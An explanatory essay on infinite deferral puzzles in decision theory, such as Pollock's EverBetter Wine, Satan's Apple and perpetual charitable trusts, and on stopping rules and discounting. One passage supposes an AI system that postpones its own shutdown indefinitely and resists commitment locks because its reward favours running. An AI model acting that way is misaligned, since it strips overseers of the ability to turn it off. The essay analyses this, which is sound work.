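# Infinite Deferral Problems and What They Imply for Shutdown and Commitment in AI Agents

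## What an infinite deferral problem is

An infinite deferral problem is a decision problem in which waiting seems right at each step but waiting at every step gives a bad outcome. Philosophers have discussed such problems since at least the 1980s, mostly through short puzzles about wine, money and the afterlife. These problems matter for the design of AI agents because an agent may have to do something eventually, such as shut down or stop asking for instructions, but always have a reason to wait one more step.

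The simplest of the puzzles comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who published it in the journal *Noûs* in 1983. An ordinary fine wine improves for some years and then spoils, but Pollock imagines an EverBetter Wine that keeps improving forever and asks when we should drink it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* reprints the passage.

Some numbers make the difficulty exact. (They are an illustration and do not come from Pollock.) The owner of the bottle has a chance to drink at step 1, at step 2, and so on without end. Drinking at step n pays n/(n+1), which is a half at step 1, two thirds at step 2, 0.9 at step 9 and 0.99 at step 99. Never drinking pays 0. Putting off the drink from step n to step n+1 therefore adds

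(n+1)/(n+2) − n/(n+1) = 1/((n+1)(n+2)),

which shrinks quickly but stays above zero. At every step, drinking at the next one is better than drinking now. An owner who acts on that comparison each time it comes up never drinks at all and gets 0, when even the young wine at step 1 would have given her a half. Always waiting is the worst plan she has, and she arrives at it through a series of comparisons that are all correct.

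The puzzle arises only if the series is endless. If the owner knows that her last chance comes at step 1,000, she should drink then, for a value of 1000/1001. The later her last chance, the closer the value of the best plan gets to 1. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter from a mathematics text on when to stop, states that results about problems with a cut-off carry over to endless ones only under extra conditions. In essence, the chapter requires the value of the cut-off problem to approach the value of the endless one as the cut-off moves later. The wine problem meets this condition, since its endless version also has plans worth as close to 1 as anyone likes. But the best plan for a finite series, drinking at the last step, doesn't carry over, because an endless series has no last step and an owner who waits for one never drinks.

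### Terms

A decision problem consists of an agent, its options at each choice, and the outcomes that follow. A plan, often called a policy or strategy, fully specifies what the agent will do at every step. In the wine example, the plans are "drink at step n", one for each n, and "never drink".

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. Under expected utility theory, an agent should choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and counts infinite or unbounded value among the main challenges to it. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, consider a ceiling on utility as a response to infinite puzzles in general, but keep it only as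 a last resort because it looks ad hoc. A ceiling would not solve the wine problem, because the payoffs in that example are already bounded below 1 and the owner still never drinks the wine.

One option dominates another if it does better whatever else happens or is chosen. The plan "drink at step n+1" beats the plan "drink at step n", but waiting at step n does not dominate drinking in this sense, because the owner might go on waiting forever, in which case she would have done better to drink.

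Reasoning about her own later choices doesn't help her either. Suppose she can count on choosing well at step n+1 if she gets there. Choosing well at that step must be worth at least (n+1)/(n+2), since she could drink the bottle then. So she should wait at step n. But the same argument applies at every step, so she always waits and collects 0, which contradicts the assumption that she would choose well. This problem does not arise in the version with a last chance at step 1,000, because she has no later choices to rely on at that step, and her earlier forecasts can rest on what she will choose there.

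An agent's horizon is how far ahead it counts consequences when it chooses. Discounting means giving later payoffs less weight, usually by a fixed factor per step. With a factor of 0.9, a payoff one step away counts for 90 percent of its full value, and a payoff two steps away counts for 81 percent. The owner of the wine has an unlimited horizon and does not discount, so a drink a million steps from now counts in full.

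*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) defines causal decision theory as recommending the choice that would cause the best outcome. Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that is the best evidence of a good outcome. The two theories can disagree about deferral when an agent's waiting now is evidence that it will wait again later. An evidential reasoner counts that evidence against waiting, while a causal reasoner considers only what waiting now would cause.

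### How it differs from procrastination

The owner of the wine differs from an ordinary procrastinator. Someone who puts off a tax return usually does so despite thinking it would be better to do it today, or because they give an evening's comfort more weight than will seem reasonable to them next week. The wine's owner has steady values, thinks clearly and doesn't suffer from weakness of will. She also has enough information, unlike people who can't decide because they fear a mistake. The usual advice to procrastinators is therefore useless to her, since more willpower would only make her stick more firmly to waiting.

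It is harder to say what, if anything, she does wrong. Arntzenius and colleagues raise this question with a puzzle called "Trumped", which they treat as a relative of Pollock's wine and of Gracely's "Devil's offer" (1988). God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he spends a day in Hell first. He will then return to Purgatory for good. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so the man would come out a day ahead, and he accepts. The next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven, to follow the two he has already earned, if he spends another day in Hell first. He accepts for the same reason. After n deals, he has spent n days in Hell and is owed 2n days in Heaven. God repeats the offer every evening and the man always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell while the number of days he is owed in Heaven keeps growing.

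Arntzenius and colleagues reject the view that each of the wine owner's choices was rational and only the pattern was irrational. They argue that people make individual decisions at particular times, so a norm that applied only to whole sequences could not move anyone to act, and that if every single choice is rational, decision theory gives no grounds for criticism. If they are right, the question is whether each choice was rational. Looking at one step alone cannot settle this, because waiting at step 50 is sensible if the owner will drink at step 51 and foolish if he never will.

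### A charitable trust that never pays out

The case closest to ordinary life comes from *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (Landesman, 1995), which considers altruists who want to do the most good but face a series of ever-better options with no best one. *Paradoxes from A to Z* (Clark, 2012) retells it. A donor puts money into a trust, and the proceeds go to fighting famine and poverty when the trust ends. The money grows somewhat faster than famine and poverty do. Whatever closing date the donor picks, a later one would help more people, but if the trust never closes, it helps no one.

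Dorf on Law's *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) gives a numerical version of the problem. A foundation starts with $100 million and no legal duty to spend at any particular pace. It exists to treat an incurable disease, and a year without symptoms costs $100 per patient, a price that never changes in real terms. If the foundation spent the whole endowment at once, it would pay for a million patient-years. If the endowment earned, say, 5 percent a year above inflation, waiting one year would raise that to 1.05 million, and waiting fifteen years would raise it to about 2.08 million. However long the foundation has already waited, it could pay for more patient-years by waiting another year.

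The trust avoids several idealisations in the older puzzles. Compound interest replaces the magic wine. The agent need not be immortal, because trustees can succeed one another, and no supernatural being has to keep making offers. An unlimited lifespan is also legally possible for the trust, since American charities may exist in perpetuity, as *Payout by Charities Over 50 Years* notes.

The paradox also depends on other idealisations. Clark's version assumes that the world lasts forever and that more money always relieves more misery. *The Philanthropist’s Paradox*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that if the world will end, there is a last date at which spending does any good, but concedes that this may not satisfy everyone. If the fund will one day be large enough to abolish poverty, Clark and the essay both identify that day as a natural time to stop. Clark adds that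 the trust could keep growing and do further good of other kinds, so he presents the date as a defensible choice without claiming that it does the most good.

The growth assumption is also open to doubt. A commenter on the essay observed that a charitable dollar buys less good as the world gets richer, so waiting does more good only while the investment return exceeds the rate of that decline. The commenter thought the two rates were about equal, as a first approximation, which would leave the donor with no general reason to wait. This is a fair objection if the trust is read as a forecast, but it doesn't affect the puzzle, which is about what a donor should do if the return does stay higher.

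American law also limits the waiting directly. A private foundation must pay out 5 percent of the value of its investment assets each year, though it can defer payment for up to five years on approved projects that would benefit from the delay. A foundation that earns 7 percent can follow this rule and still grow, so its trustees have as much reason as before to hold on to the remainder. The rule doesn't determine when they should close the foundation, but it prevents the disastrous outcome in which the foundation never closes and helps no one.

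### Four sources of endless waiting

Several different mechanisms can keep an agent waiting. There may be no best option, so the agent can always find a better plan than the one it is considering. The payoff may jump at infinity, meaning that plans get better the longer they wait, but waiting forever, which is their limit, is far worse than any of them. Satan's Apple, a puzzle about taking infinitely many slices of an apple, has this kind of jump. The horizon may move with the agent, so that the best moment to act is always a fixed distance ahead. Or the agent may leave the button alone today because it trusts a successor, usually its later self, to press it, and the successor may reason the same way.

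EverBetter Wine has no best option, and its values jump at infinity. Both features disappear if never drinking is worth 1 instead of 0. The values of later and later drinks then climb toward the value of never drinking, which becomes the best plan. An owner who waits forever in this version makes no mistake, although she behaves exactly like the owner in the original who ends up with nothing. Endless waiting therefore doesn't prove that an agent faces an infinite deferral problem, because that also depends on what waiting forever is worth to the agent.

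### Bad for the agent or bad for someone else

The owner of the wine loses by her own standards, because she carries out the plan she ranks last. The same is true of Landesman's donor, who wanted to relieve poverty but relieved none.

Whether a delay is bad in this sense can depend on fine details of what the agent values. *The Philanthropist's Paradox* compares two donors whose money doubles every fifty years. Giving in 2017 would produce 100 units of happiness, and waiting until 2217 would produce sixteen times as much. One donor is a totalist, who wants the greatest total happiness over the whole history of the universe, so he counts the wait as a success even if he gives the money away only near the end of time. The other is a presentist, who cares only about people who exist when he chooses. By the standards he holds in 2017, a gift in 2217 is worth nothing, because everyone he cares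 about will be dead.

So the presentist intends to give in 2067, while some of them are alive. But by 2067 new people exist and he cares about them too, so he decides to wait again by the same reasoning. He ends up making the same gift as the totalist, on the same date, which does no good for the people he cared about in 2017. His principle stays the same, but the people it covers change, so if we call the outcome "bad by his own standards", we have to specify the date at which we are applying them.

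Other deferrals do not harm the agent. A builder who charges by the day and always finds another day's work faces no paradox, because the client bears the loss. An AI system that keeps postponing its own shutdown may be in the same position. Casper notes that turning a system off, or altering its reward function, will typically rank poorly under its current reward function. If so, a system that postpones shutdown at every step, and so forever, may do well by that function while the people who wanted it off bear the loss.

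The two kinds of case call for different remedies. An owner who foresaw that she would otherwise wait forever would pay for a lock that made her open the bottle at step 1,000, even though step 1,001 would be slightly better. A system whose reward favours continuing to run would not benefit from such a lock and has some reason to avoid one, so its overseers would have to impose the limit or change what the system gains by continuing.

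## Payoffs that jump at infinity

The owner of the EverBetter Wine goes wrong over time, by waiting at one step after another. Satan's Apple, a puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, has a similar structure but can do without time altogether. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and numbered them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Eve may take whichever pieces she likes. If she takes finitely many, she suffers no penalty. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, although she still gets to eat what she took. Her first priority is to stay in the Garden, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible. In the version discussed here she makes one choice, which settles for every piece whether she takes it. (If she decides piece by piece instead, the answer depends partly on whether she can bind herself in advance.)

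Suppose piece n is worth 1/2ⁿ to Eve and leaving the Garden is worth −1,000 (these numbers are not part of the original puzzle). Taking the first n pieces is then worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. Taking every piece is worth 1 − 1,000 = −999.

### Satan's argument

Satan advises Eve to think about one piece at a time, starting with piece 1. His argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose Eve takes only finitely many of the other pieces. Taking piece 1 as well gives her more apple, and she still avoids the penalty.
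2. Suppose she takes infinitely many of the other pieces. She has to leave the Garden anyway, and with piece 1 she has more apple to eat on the way out.
3. So taking piece 1 dominates rejecting it.
4. So Eve should choose a plan that includes piece 1.
5. The same reasoning works for every other piece, so she should choose the plan that includes them all.

Arntzenius and colleagues agree that taking piece 1 dominates rejecting it, but deny that Eve must therefore choose a plan that includes piece 1. If rationality always required the dominant choice for each piece, she would have to take every piece. They think this is absurd, because she would do better by taking none.

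The inference looks convincing because it works whenever there are finitely many options. Arntzenius and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a party outfit from a finite wardrobe. Whatever else she wears, her green trousers go better with it than any other pair would. Since there are finitely many outfits, at least one is best. An outfit with other trousers can't be best, because changing into the green ones would improve it. So every best outfit includes the green trousers, and she should wear them.

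This proof requires that a best outfit exist, but Eve has no best plan. She can improve any plan with finitely many pieces by adding another, and any plan with infinitely many by taking nothing instead. The penalty applies only to an infinite collection, so Eve could safely add a billion pieces to a finite plan, and there is no particular piece at which she should have stopped.

Arntzenius and colleagues think there is no single answer to which plan she should choose. As a rough guide, they suggest taking some very large finite number of pieces. With the numbers above, the first twenty pieces bring her within a millionth of the ceiling. The guide works only if there is a ceiling. If God let someone choose any finite lifespan, and each extra year were worth as much as the one before, there would be no upper limit to approach. Longer lifespans would still rank above shorter ones, but no choice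 would rank highest.

### Offers that look good one at a time

The man in "Trumped" would come out n days ahead if he stopped after n of God's deals. His plans therefore get better without limit as n grows, but never stopping is catastrophic.

Rouble Trouble fits a similar series into one hour. A man pays the Bank of Russia a million dollars for the right to receive infinitely many offers. At 12:00 the bank gives him roubles 1 to 10, on condition that he burns rouble 1. At 12:30 it gives him roubles 11 to 20, on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he holds, which is now rouble 2. It makes the next offer at 12:45, and the gaps keep halving, so all the offers come before 1:00. He accepts each one and has 9n roubles after n offers. At 1:00 he has none, because for every n he burned rouble n at the nth offer.

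The size of the pile before 1:00 does not determine how many roubles he has at 1:00. Suppose the bank had asked him to burn the highest-numbered rouble each time. He would have burned roubles 10, 20, 30 and so on, and his pile would have been as large after every offer as in the original story. But at 1:00 he would have had infinitely many roubles, including numbers 1 to 9.

Arntzenius and colleagues trace both men's losses to the mistake of judging each offer without asking which later offers they will accept. The bank's first offer is worth nine roubles to someone who will accept only finitely many of the later ones, but nothing to someone who will accept infinitely many, because he will end up with only ashes whether or not he takes it. They add that "Trumped" leaves out facts the man would need. It does not specify whether God will make another offer after a refusal, or whether the man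 knows the offers in advance.

They don't regard this as a full answer, because Eve does not make the same mistake. Satan's argument covers every pattern of choices about the other pieces, and following it still gets her expelled from the Garden.

### Eating slowly forever

Eve might try to avoid the penalty by eating one piece a day forever, so that there is no day on which she has eaten infinitely many. In *God Meets Satan's Apple*, Rubio (2017) calls this a pseudo-solution and shows its weakness with St Peter's Offer, a puzzle from *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (Bartha, Barker and Hájek, 2014). St Peter meets a new arrival at the gates of heaven and lets her choose how many days she will spend inside. She makes one tick mark for each day in an infinitely long notebook, but she has to make the marks in hell.

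Suppose each mark takes one second. Another mark then always adds a day in heaven in exchange for a second in hell, which is an excellent trade. But if she keeps marking forever, however slowly, she never leaves hell.

Eve enjoys each piece as she eats it and is penalized only if she finishes an infinite collection. If she eats slowly enough never to finish, eating forever is no longer a disaster, just as never drinking was no disaster in the version of the wine problem that made it worth 1. Slowing down does not help the woman in hell with the notebook. She suffers as she goes along and receives her reward only after she stops, so never stopping is bad for her however slowly she goes.

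As in the wine problem, continuing for one more step does not dominate stopping. But Rubio takes another rule from Bartha and colleagues, under which a choice is impermissible if some alternative to it belongs to a plan that is better than every plan containing that choice. Stopping after n marks gives her n days in heaven. Making another mark belongs to the plan of stopping after n + 1, which is better. So the rule forbids her to stop at any point, even though it looks like harmless forward planning.

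### The general pattern

Bartha and colleagues call what these puzzles have in common discontinuity at infinity. Their definition relies on the idea that a series of plans can approach another plan. "Take the first n pieces" agrees with "take every piece" about pieces 1 to n, so as n grows the two plans differ only further and further along the apple. Writing "<" for "is worse than" and an arrow for "approaches", the troublesome pattern is

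A < A₁ < A₂ < A₃ < … → A.

Each plan in the series is better than the one before, and all of them are better than A, but the series approaches A. In Satan's Apple, A is the plan to take every piece.

Bartha and colleagues call preferences with this pattern transfinitely intransitive. Ordinary transitivity applies to finite chains, so if A is worse than A₁ and A₁ is worse than A₂, then A is worse than A₂. If it also applied from the start of an infinite chain to its end, A would be worse than itself.

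Their theorem shows that any utility function that represents transfinitely intransitive preferences must be discontinuous, meaning that plans can become as similar as you like to A without their values approaching A's value. This follows because every plan from A₁ onward is worth at least as much as A₁, which is worth more than A. So the plans' values stay above A's by at least the difference between A₁ and A, however similar to A the plans become. In Eve's case that difference is 999.5, because taking piece 1 alone is worth 0.5 and taking everything is worth −999.

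A partial converse shows which jumps cause the problem. If the values of nearby plans always settle toward some limit, the pattern arises exactly when some plan's value lies below the limit of the values around it and other plans, arbitrarily close to it, also have values below that limit. An upward jump is harmless because the endless plan is then worth more than the limit. A downward jump can be harmless too. If Eve cared only about staying in the Garden and not about eating apple, all her finite plans would be equally good, and she would have no reason to move from one to the next. Eve's trouble requires both the drop and a series of improvements that leads to it. Some remedies, such as discounting, work by removing the drop.

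### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each attractive to the agent, that returns her to where she started with less money. In the standard case, which Gustafsson describes in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, she trades it for C and then trades C for B. She then pays a small sum to trade B for A, so she has A again but less money. Many philosophers take this as evidence that circular preferences are irrational.

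A trader can money-pump Eve even though her preferences are not cyclic. Suppose she starts with the plan of taking every piece. The trader lets her switch to taking only piece 1, for a fee worth 1/4 to her. He then offers to add piece 2, worth 1/4, for a fee of 1/8, then piece 3, worth 1/8, for a fee of 1/16, and so on. Every trade is worth more to her than it costs. If they complete the whole series within an hour, she has paid 1/2 in fees and is back to her original plan, which is among those she ranks lowest.

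Eve's desires to stay in the Garden and to have more apple have no obvious fault. Bartha and colleagues consider several ways to save her, including binding and models of how her expectations about her own choices change as she deliberates. They conclude that if these fail, the examples show that money-pump arguments are invalid, because someone can be money-pumped even when her preferences have no apparent fault.

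Arntzenius and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that look favourable one by one but together guarantee a loss. In one of their examples, a fair coin is tossed until it lands tails. Bet 1 wins $3 if the first tails comes on toss 1. Bet 2 loses $4 in that case but wins $9 if the first tails comes on toss 2. Bet 3 loses $10 if it comes on toss 2 and wins $21 if it comes on toss 3, and the later bets continue the pattern. (Bet 1 also loses $1 if tails never comes, which has probability zero.) The expected gains are $1.50, $0.25, $0.125 and so on, so the first n bets together have an expected value of 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars. But someone who takes all the bets is certain to lose exactly $1. If the first tails comes on toss 2, for instance, bet 2 wins $9 and bet 3 loses $10.

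The usual argument against such a bettor assumes that anyone who judges every bet in a package favourable is committed to judging the whole package favourable. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that Eve can judge every piece of apple worth taking without being committed to taking them all. Since the assumption fails for infinite packages of ordinary deals, they see no reason to trust it for infinite packages of bets.

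Gustafsson defends money-pump arguments by distinguishing between giving up a sure benefit and being exploited. In *Money-Pump Arguments* he considers an agent who owns A and can trade up to slightly better versions of it forever, but who ends up with less than A if she accepts every trade. Wherever she stops, she gives up a sure benefit, because one more trade would have been better. Gustafsson accepts that this can happen to a rational person. But he argues that she doesn't have to let herself be exploited, because she can keep A. If only exploitation counts as a sign of irrationality, the infinite pump doesn't show that her innocent preferences are irrational, and money-pump arguments don't prove too much.

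Gustafsson argues for walking away with A because any later stopping point would be arbitrary. The agent might plan to stop after a googolplex of trades, but once there she would have no reason to care about that number and would want to go on. Randomising has a similar weakness. If she gave herself a tiny chance of stopping at each trade, she would be certain to stop eventually, but only if she followed the dice when the result was to stop. Gustafsson presents this argument as a sketch, and it has the unattractive consequence that the agent gives up every improvement on A, including the first, because she cannot justify any particular place to stop. This seems too cautious for Eve when she chooses all at once, since she could take a million pieces and would face no later choice at which to regret having picked an arbitrary number.

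In *Transfinitely Transitive Value*, Kowalczyk (2021) is more willing to draw conclusions from infinite chains. He argues that transfinite transitivity is a true generalisation of ordinary transitivity. He holds that it helps guarantee that there are best options in an important range of infinite decision problems, and that money-pump arguments support it. If it were a general requirement of rationality, Eve's preferences would violate it.

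That would be a serious charge against someone who wants apple and a home. Kowalczyk also notes that the principle needs a measure of closeness, and that its appeal depends on which measure is used. Eve could use this in her defence, because she cares most about whether she takes finitely or infinitely many pieces. By that standard, a plan to take a billion pieces is no closer to taking them all than a plan to take one.

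### When a dominated plan is a mistake

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude from Satan's Apple that rationality does not require dominant choices in infinite cases. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, object that this conclusion is too broad. Their example is Lin, who values every extra dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble. The ticket pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on toss 1, $4 if on toss 2, $8 if on toss 3, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payout, so the ticket is worth more to Lin than any finite sum.

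Someone in Long Beach offers Lin a ticket for the same gamble with a different coin, plus $100, in exchange for hers. She spends $50 on the trip. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is now worth far more to her than $116, so she goes home without trading. The same would have happened whatever the other ticket had paid, since every possible payout is finite. She would certainly have saved $50 by staying home.

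Lin's case also involves infinity, but her choice is easier to criticise than Eve's. Whichever plan Eve picks, there is a better one, so it isn't much of a criticism that she could have done better. Lin could have stayed at home, which beat what she did and which no other plan was sure to beat. Russell and Isaacs argue that choosing a dominated plan is a mistake when such an alternative exists, whether the case is finite or infinite. They also point out that Arntzenius and colleagues use a separate argument in cases like Lin's, that a series of rational choices leaves nothing to criticise. This argument does not depend on infinity, so if it works, it also undermines the familiar finite money pumps.

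Russell and Isaacs's test gives no grounds for criticising Eve for taking every piece, because every plan that beats hers is itself beaten by another. Rubio proposes another modest rule, which forbids an option if every other available option dominates it. This rules out marking the notebook forever, but not taking the whole apple, since taking every piece except piece 1 would be slightly worse. To criticise Eve, one has to compare the outcomes directly, as Arntzenius and colleagues do: she took everything when she could have taken nothing and been far better off.

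### Excluding the infinite cases

The remaining option is to bar such cases from decision theory. A cap on utility would block the coin bets, whose stakes grow without limit, but it would not help Eve or the owner of the wine. It also need not help the man in "Trumped", because every further deal can still be an improvement if the value of his net days in Heaven rises toward a ceiling.

A cap also excludes people who seem perfectly coherent. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a Methuselah who would prefer any chance of a longer life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar, provided the extension was long enough, so his utilities have no upper bound. Russell and Isaacs also find the usual arguments for a cap weak. They argue that we can avoid Lin's problem by ruling out only endless sequences of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, compared with a fixed baseline. Eve's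 preferences already meet this condition, so it does not protect her.

Allowing only finitely many options would deal with all the puzzles, because a finite set of ranked plans always has a best one. But it would rule out Satan's argument without explaining what was wrong with it. Arntzenius and colleagues could explain the error only by comparing the infinite case of the apple with a finite case about a wardrobe.

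*A Proof of the Impossibility of Completing Infinitely Many Tasks* (Gwiazda, 2012) offers a more principled restriction. Gwiazda argues that an agent who does tasks one at a time can reach zero remaining tasks only after having exactly one left. With infinitely many tasks, there is never a moment when exactly one is left, so the agent never finishes.

Gwiazda's view would reverse the verdict on a puzzle similar to Rouble Trouble, from Barrett and Arntzenius (1999). At offer n, an agent can take one dollar, or take 2ⁿ⁺¹ dollar bills and return the lowest-numbered bill she has. After three offers, the modest strategy of always taking one dollar has earned $3, and the greedy strategy of always taking the larger sum has earned $25. On the standard view, the greedy agent ends with nothing because she has returned every bill. On Gwiazda's view, there is no state after infinitely many offers, so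 the greedy strategy is better. For the same reason, the trader could not finish pumping Eve.

Most writers reject Gwiazda's premise. They reply that each task is done at some time before the end, so none remain at the end, and that only a finite series needs a step from one remaining task to zero. Gwiazda answers that this assumes what is in dispute, though his opponents can say the same of his premise. Even if he is right, some of the puzzles remain. Eve makes a single choice when she chooses all at once, and the man in "Trumped" can spend every day in Hell without ever completing anything.

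### Choices that cannot all be right

Bacon (2020), in *Counterfactuals, Infinity and Paradox*, discusses a puzzle that he first presented as a supertask, an infinite series of acts within a finite time. The later version requires only a past with no first day. Every day, a man decides whether to press a button, and a display shows him whether he has pressed it before. The first press ever gives him a chocolate, and any later press gives him a painful shock. On any given day, it seems obvious that he should press the button if he has never done so, and otherwise not press it.

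He can't make the right choice every day. If he never presses, he misses a chocolate each day. If he presses on some day and is right to do so, it must be his first press. But he also hadn't pressed by the day before, so he should have pressed on that day instead.

The man with the button fails differently from Eve, who can take every piece and whose case is disputed only over whether she has reason to. He cannot act as he has reason to on every day, so anyone in his position must act irrationally at some point. Bacon answered in 2011 that a person could still be disposed to choose rightly on each day, as long as he never faced the whole series.

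A result by the philosopher Kit Fine casts doubt on that answer. Suppose there were some day up to which the man had always left the button alone. Given his disposition, for any particular day, he would then have pressed the button on or before that day. Together, these conclusions imply that there would be no such day, which contradicts the supposition. So even the disposition is impossible if the ordinary rules for reasoning about what would have happened are correct.

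Bacon finds the same difficulty in an older puzzle by José Benardete. A man wants to walk a mile, and infinitely many gods intend to stop him. One will build a wall at the half-mile mark if he gets that far, another at the quarter-mile mark, another at the eighth, and so on. He cannot move forward at all, because to go any distance he would have to pass marks where a god would have stopped him, and so no god ever builds a wall. The usual response is to accept that the gods can have these intentions and that the man stays where he is with nothing in his way. Bacon shows that, by the same rules of reasoning, the gods could not all have the corresponding dispositions, even if the man never tried to walk. Bacon prefers to solve both puzzles by weakening the logic of counterfactuals. He regards the step that combines infinitely many conclusions into one as unassailable, so he gives up a different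 rule.

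## Stopping rules, deadlines and discounting

Mathematicians who study gambling met the wine owner's problem in another form. They asked when a strategy is optimal for a gambler who can play for as long as he likes. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage answered this in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965) with two conditions. The strategy must be thrifty, meaning that it never gives up value the gambler could still attain, and equalizing, meaning that he eventually collects the value he has kept within reach. *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Karatzas and Sudderth, 2010) states that, "in great generality", a strategy is optimal if and only if it meets both conditions.

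### Thrifty and equalizing plans

The attainable value at any point is the upper limit of what the agent's remaining plans are worth, whether or not any plan reaches it. While the bottle of EverBetter Wine is unopened, the attainable value is 1, because the owner can still get as close to 1 as she likes. Waiting once more leaves it at 1, so the plan of always waiting is thrifty. It isn't equalizing, because she never collects any of that value. Drinking at step n is equalizing, because she collects all that the wine is then worth. It isn't thrifty, because it lowers the attainable value from 1 to n/(n+1), a loss of 1/(n+1).

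Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, define the two conditions with three numbers. V* is the attainable value at the start, and V is what the plan actually delivers. The third number, Λ, adds what the plan has collected so far to what is still attainable, takes the expected total, and follows it to its limit as the steps go by. A plan is thrifty if V* = Λ and equalizing if Λ = V. Its whole shortfall is therefore

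V* − V = (V* − Λ) + (Λ − V),

where the first bracket is the value given up along the way and the second is the value preserved but never collected. "Drink at step 99" loses 0.01 + 0, and "never drink" loses 0 + 1.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a plan is thrifty exactly when each of its choices preserves the attainable value, so an agent can check thriftiness one step at a time. The owner who checks at every step whether waiting has reduced the value she can still attain will always correctly find that it has not. But whether her plan is equalizing depends on the long run, so she cannot determine it from any finite stretch of waiting.

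*On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (Sudderth, 1972) extends the theory to strategies that are only nearly optimal, which Dubins and Savage had not considered. These matter more to the owner, who has no optimal plan. If she will settle for coming within 0.01 of the upper limit, she can plan to drink at step 99 or any later step, but never drinking does not qualify.

Applied work often assumes this difficulty away. Chatterjee and colleagues want to maximise the chance that a system reaches a target before it enters a danger zone, as when an aircraft has to reach its destination without a collision. If the aircraft could circle safely beside the airport forever, circling would be thrifty, because a safe landing would always remain possible, but the aircraft would never land. Their theorem that a best plan exists excludes this case by assuming that every plan in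 the relevant class reaches either the target or the danger zone in finite time. All those plans are then equalizing, so only thriftiness is left to check. In *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008), every strategy is also equalizing, so that condition becomes "moot". An agent that can wait forever does not meet the assumptions of such theorems.

### Checking a plan one step at a time

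Game theorists use the one-step deviation test as a convenient way to check whether a plan is optimal. A plan passes if, at every point the agent might reach, the agent would do no better by changing its choice there and following the plan everywhere else. Ray (2006), in *An Infinite Extensive Form*, traces the test to work by David Blackwell in 1965.

The test is reliable for problems of finite length. Tamuz's *Undergraduate Game Theory Lecture Notes* (2018) proves this by considering the latest point from which the agent could improve on the plan. Nothing after that point needs changing, so changing the one choice made there is enough to improve the plan. An endless problem may have no such latest point.

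The test still works for endless problems if payoffs are continuous at infinity. Dall'Ara defines this condition by comparing courses of play that agree for the first k steps. The largest possible difference between their payoffs must shrink to zero as k grows, so that very late events have very little effect. Discounted sums of payoffs meet the condition if there is a fixed limit on the payoff at each step.

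The proof in Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* shows where continuity is needed. Suppose that a plan passes the test but another plan beats it. Because late steps matter so little, the agent can follow the better plan for some finite number of steps, return to the original, and keep at least half of the gain. The agent then undoes those changes one at a time, starting with the last. The last change is a single departure from the original plan, which passed the test, so undoing it does not make the agent worse off. The same reasoning applies to each earlier change once the later ones are undone. When only one change is left, the agent is still better off than under the original plan, which contradicts the assumption that the plan passed.

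To show what goes wrong without continuity, Ray describes a one-person game in which the player, Fred, says "1" or "0" at each step forever. Fred gets a payoff of 1 if he says "1" infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. Always saying "0" loses, but it passes the test because changing one answer would still leave him with a payoff of 0. Even changing a million answers would not help. In fact, every plan passes the test, since no single answer affects whether he says "1" infinitely often.

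Unlike the owner of the wine, Fred has a best plan: say "1" every time. His trouble comes entirely from the jump at infinity. Always saying "0" is thrifty, because he can still win after any finite number of zeros and so one more does no harm, but it isn't equalizing.

The wine problem lacks continuity too, since "never drink" and "drink at step n" agree until step n and then differ in value by almost 1. The test gives the opposite result here, because every plan fails it. A full plan specifies what the owner would do at each step if she still had the bottle. If the plan is to drink at infinitely many steps, then at any of them she would do better to wait for the next. If the plan is to drink at only finitely many, then after the last of them she would wait forever, when she would do better to drink at once. The test correctly shows that none of her plans is best, but this doesn't help her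 choose one.

### Discounting the wine

Ray calls continuity at infinity "effectively the discounting assumption", and discounting does give the wine's owner a best plan. Suppose she discounts by a factor γ per step. Seen from step 1, drinking at step n is now worth γⁿ⁻¹ · n/(n+1). At step n, waiting once more is better if

γ · (n+1)/(n+2) > n/(n+1),

which rearranges to γ > 1 − 1/(n+1)², or

n + 1 < 1/√(1 − γ).

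With a discount factor of 0.99, the right-hand side is 10, so the owner should wait through step 8 and then drink at step 9 or 10, which are equally good. With a factor of 0.999, it is about 31.6, so she should drink at step 31. The stopping time grows roughly as 1 over the square root of 1 − γ, so dividing 1 − γ by 100 makes her wait about ten times as long.

| Factor per step | Best step to drink | Undiscounted value of the drink |
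|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 9 or 10 | 0.90 or 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 31 | 0.97 |
| 0.9999 | 99 or 100 | 0.99 |
| 0.999999 | 999 or 1,000 | 0.999 |

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give an artificial agent the same series of rewards, starting with 1/2 and 2/3, and likewise find that it stops at a finite time if its discount factor is fixed. The agent also keeps to its plan, because it compares step 31 with step 32 the same way at step 1 as it does at step 31. Some other patterns of discounting don't have this property.

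Discounting works here because it removes the sudden drop in value between drinking very late and never drinking. As the delay grows, the discounted value of the drink falls toward 0, which is the value of never drinking.

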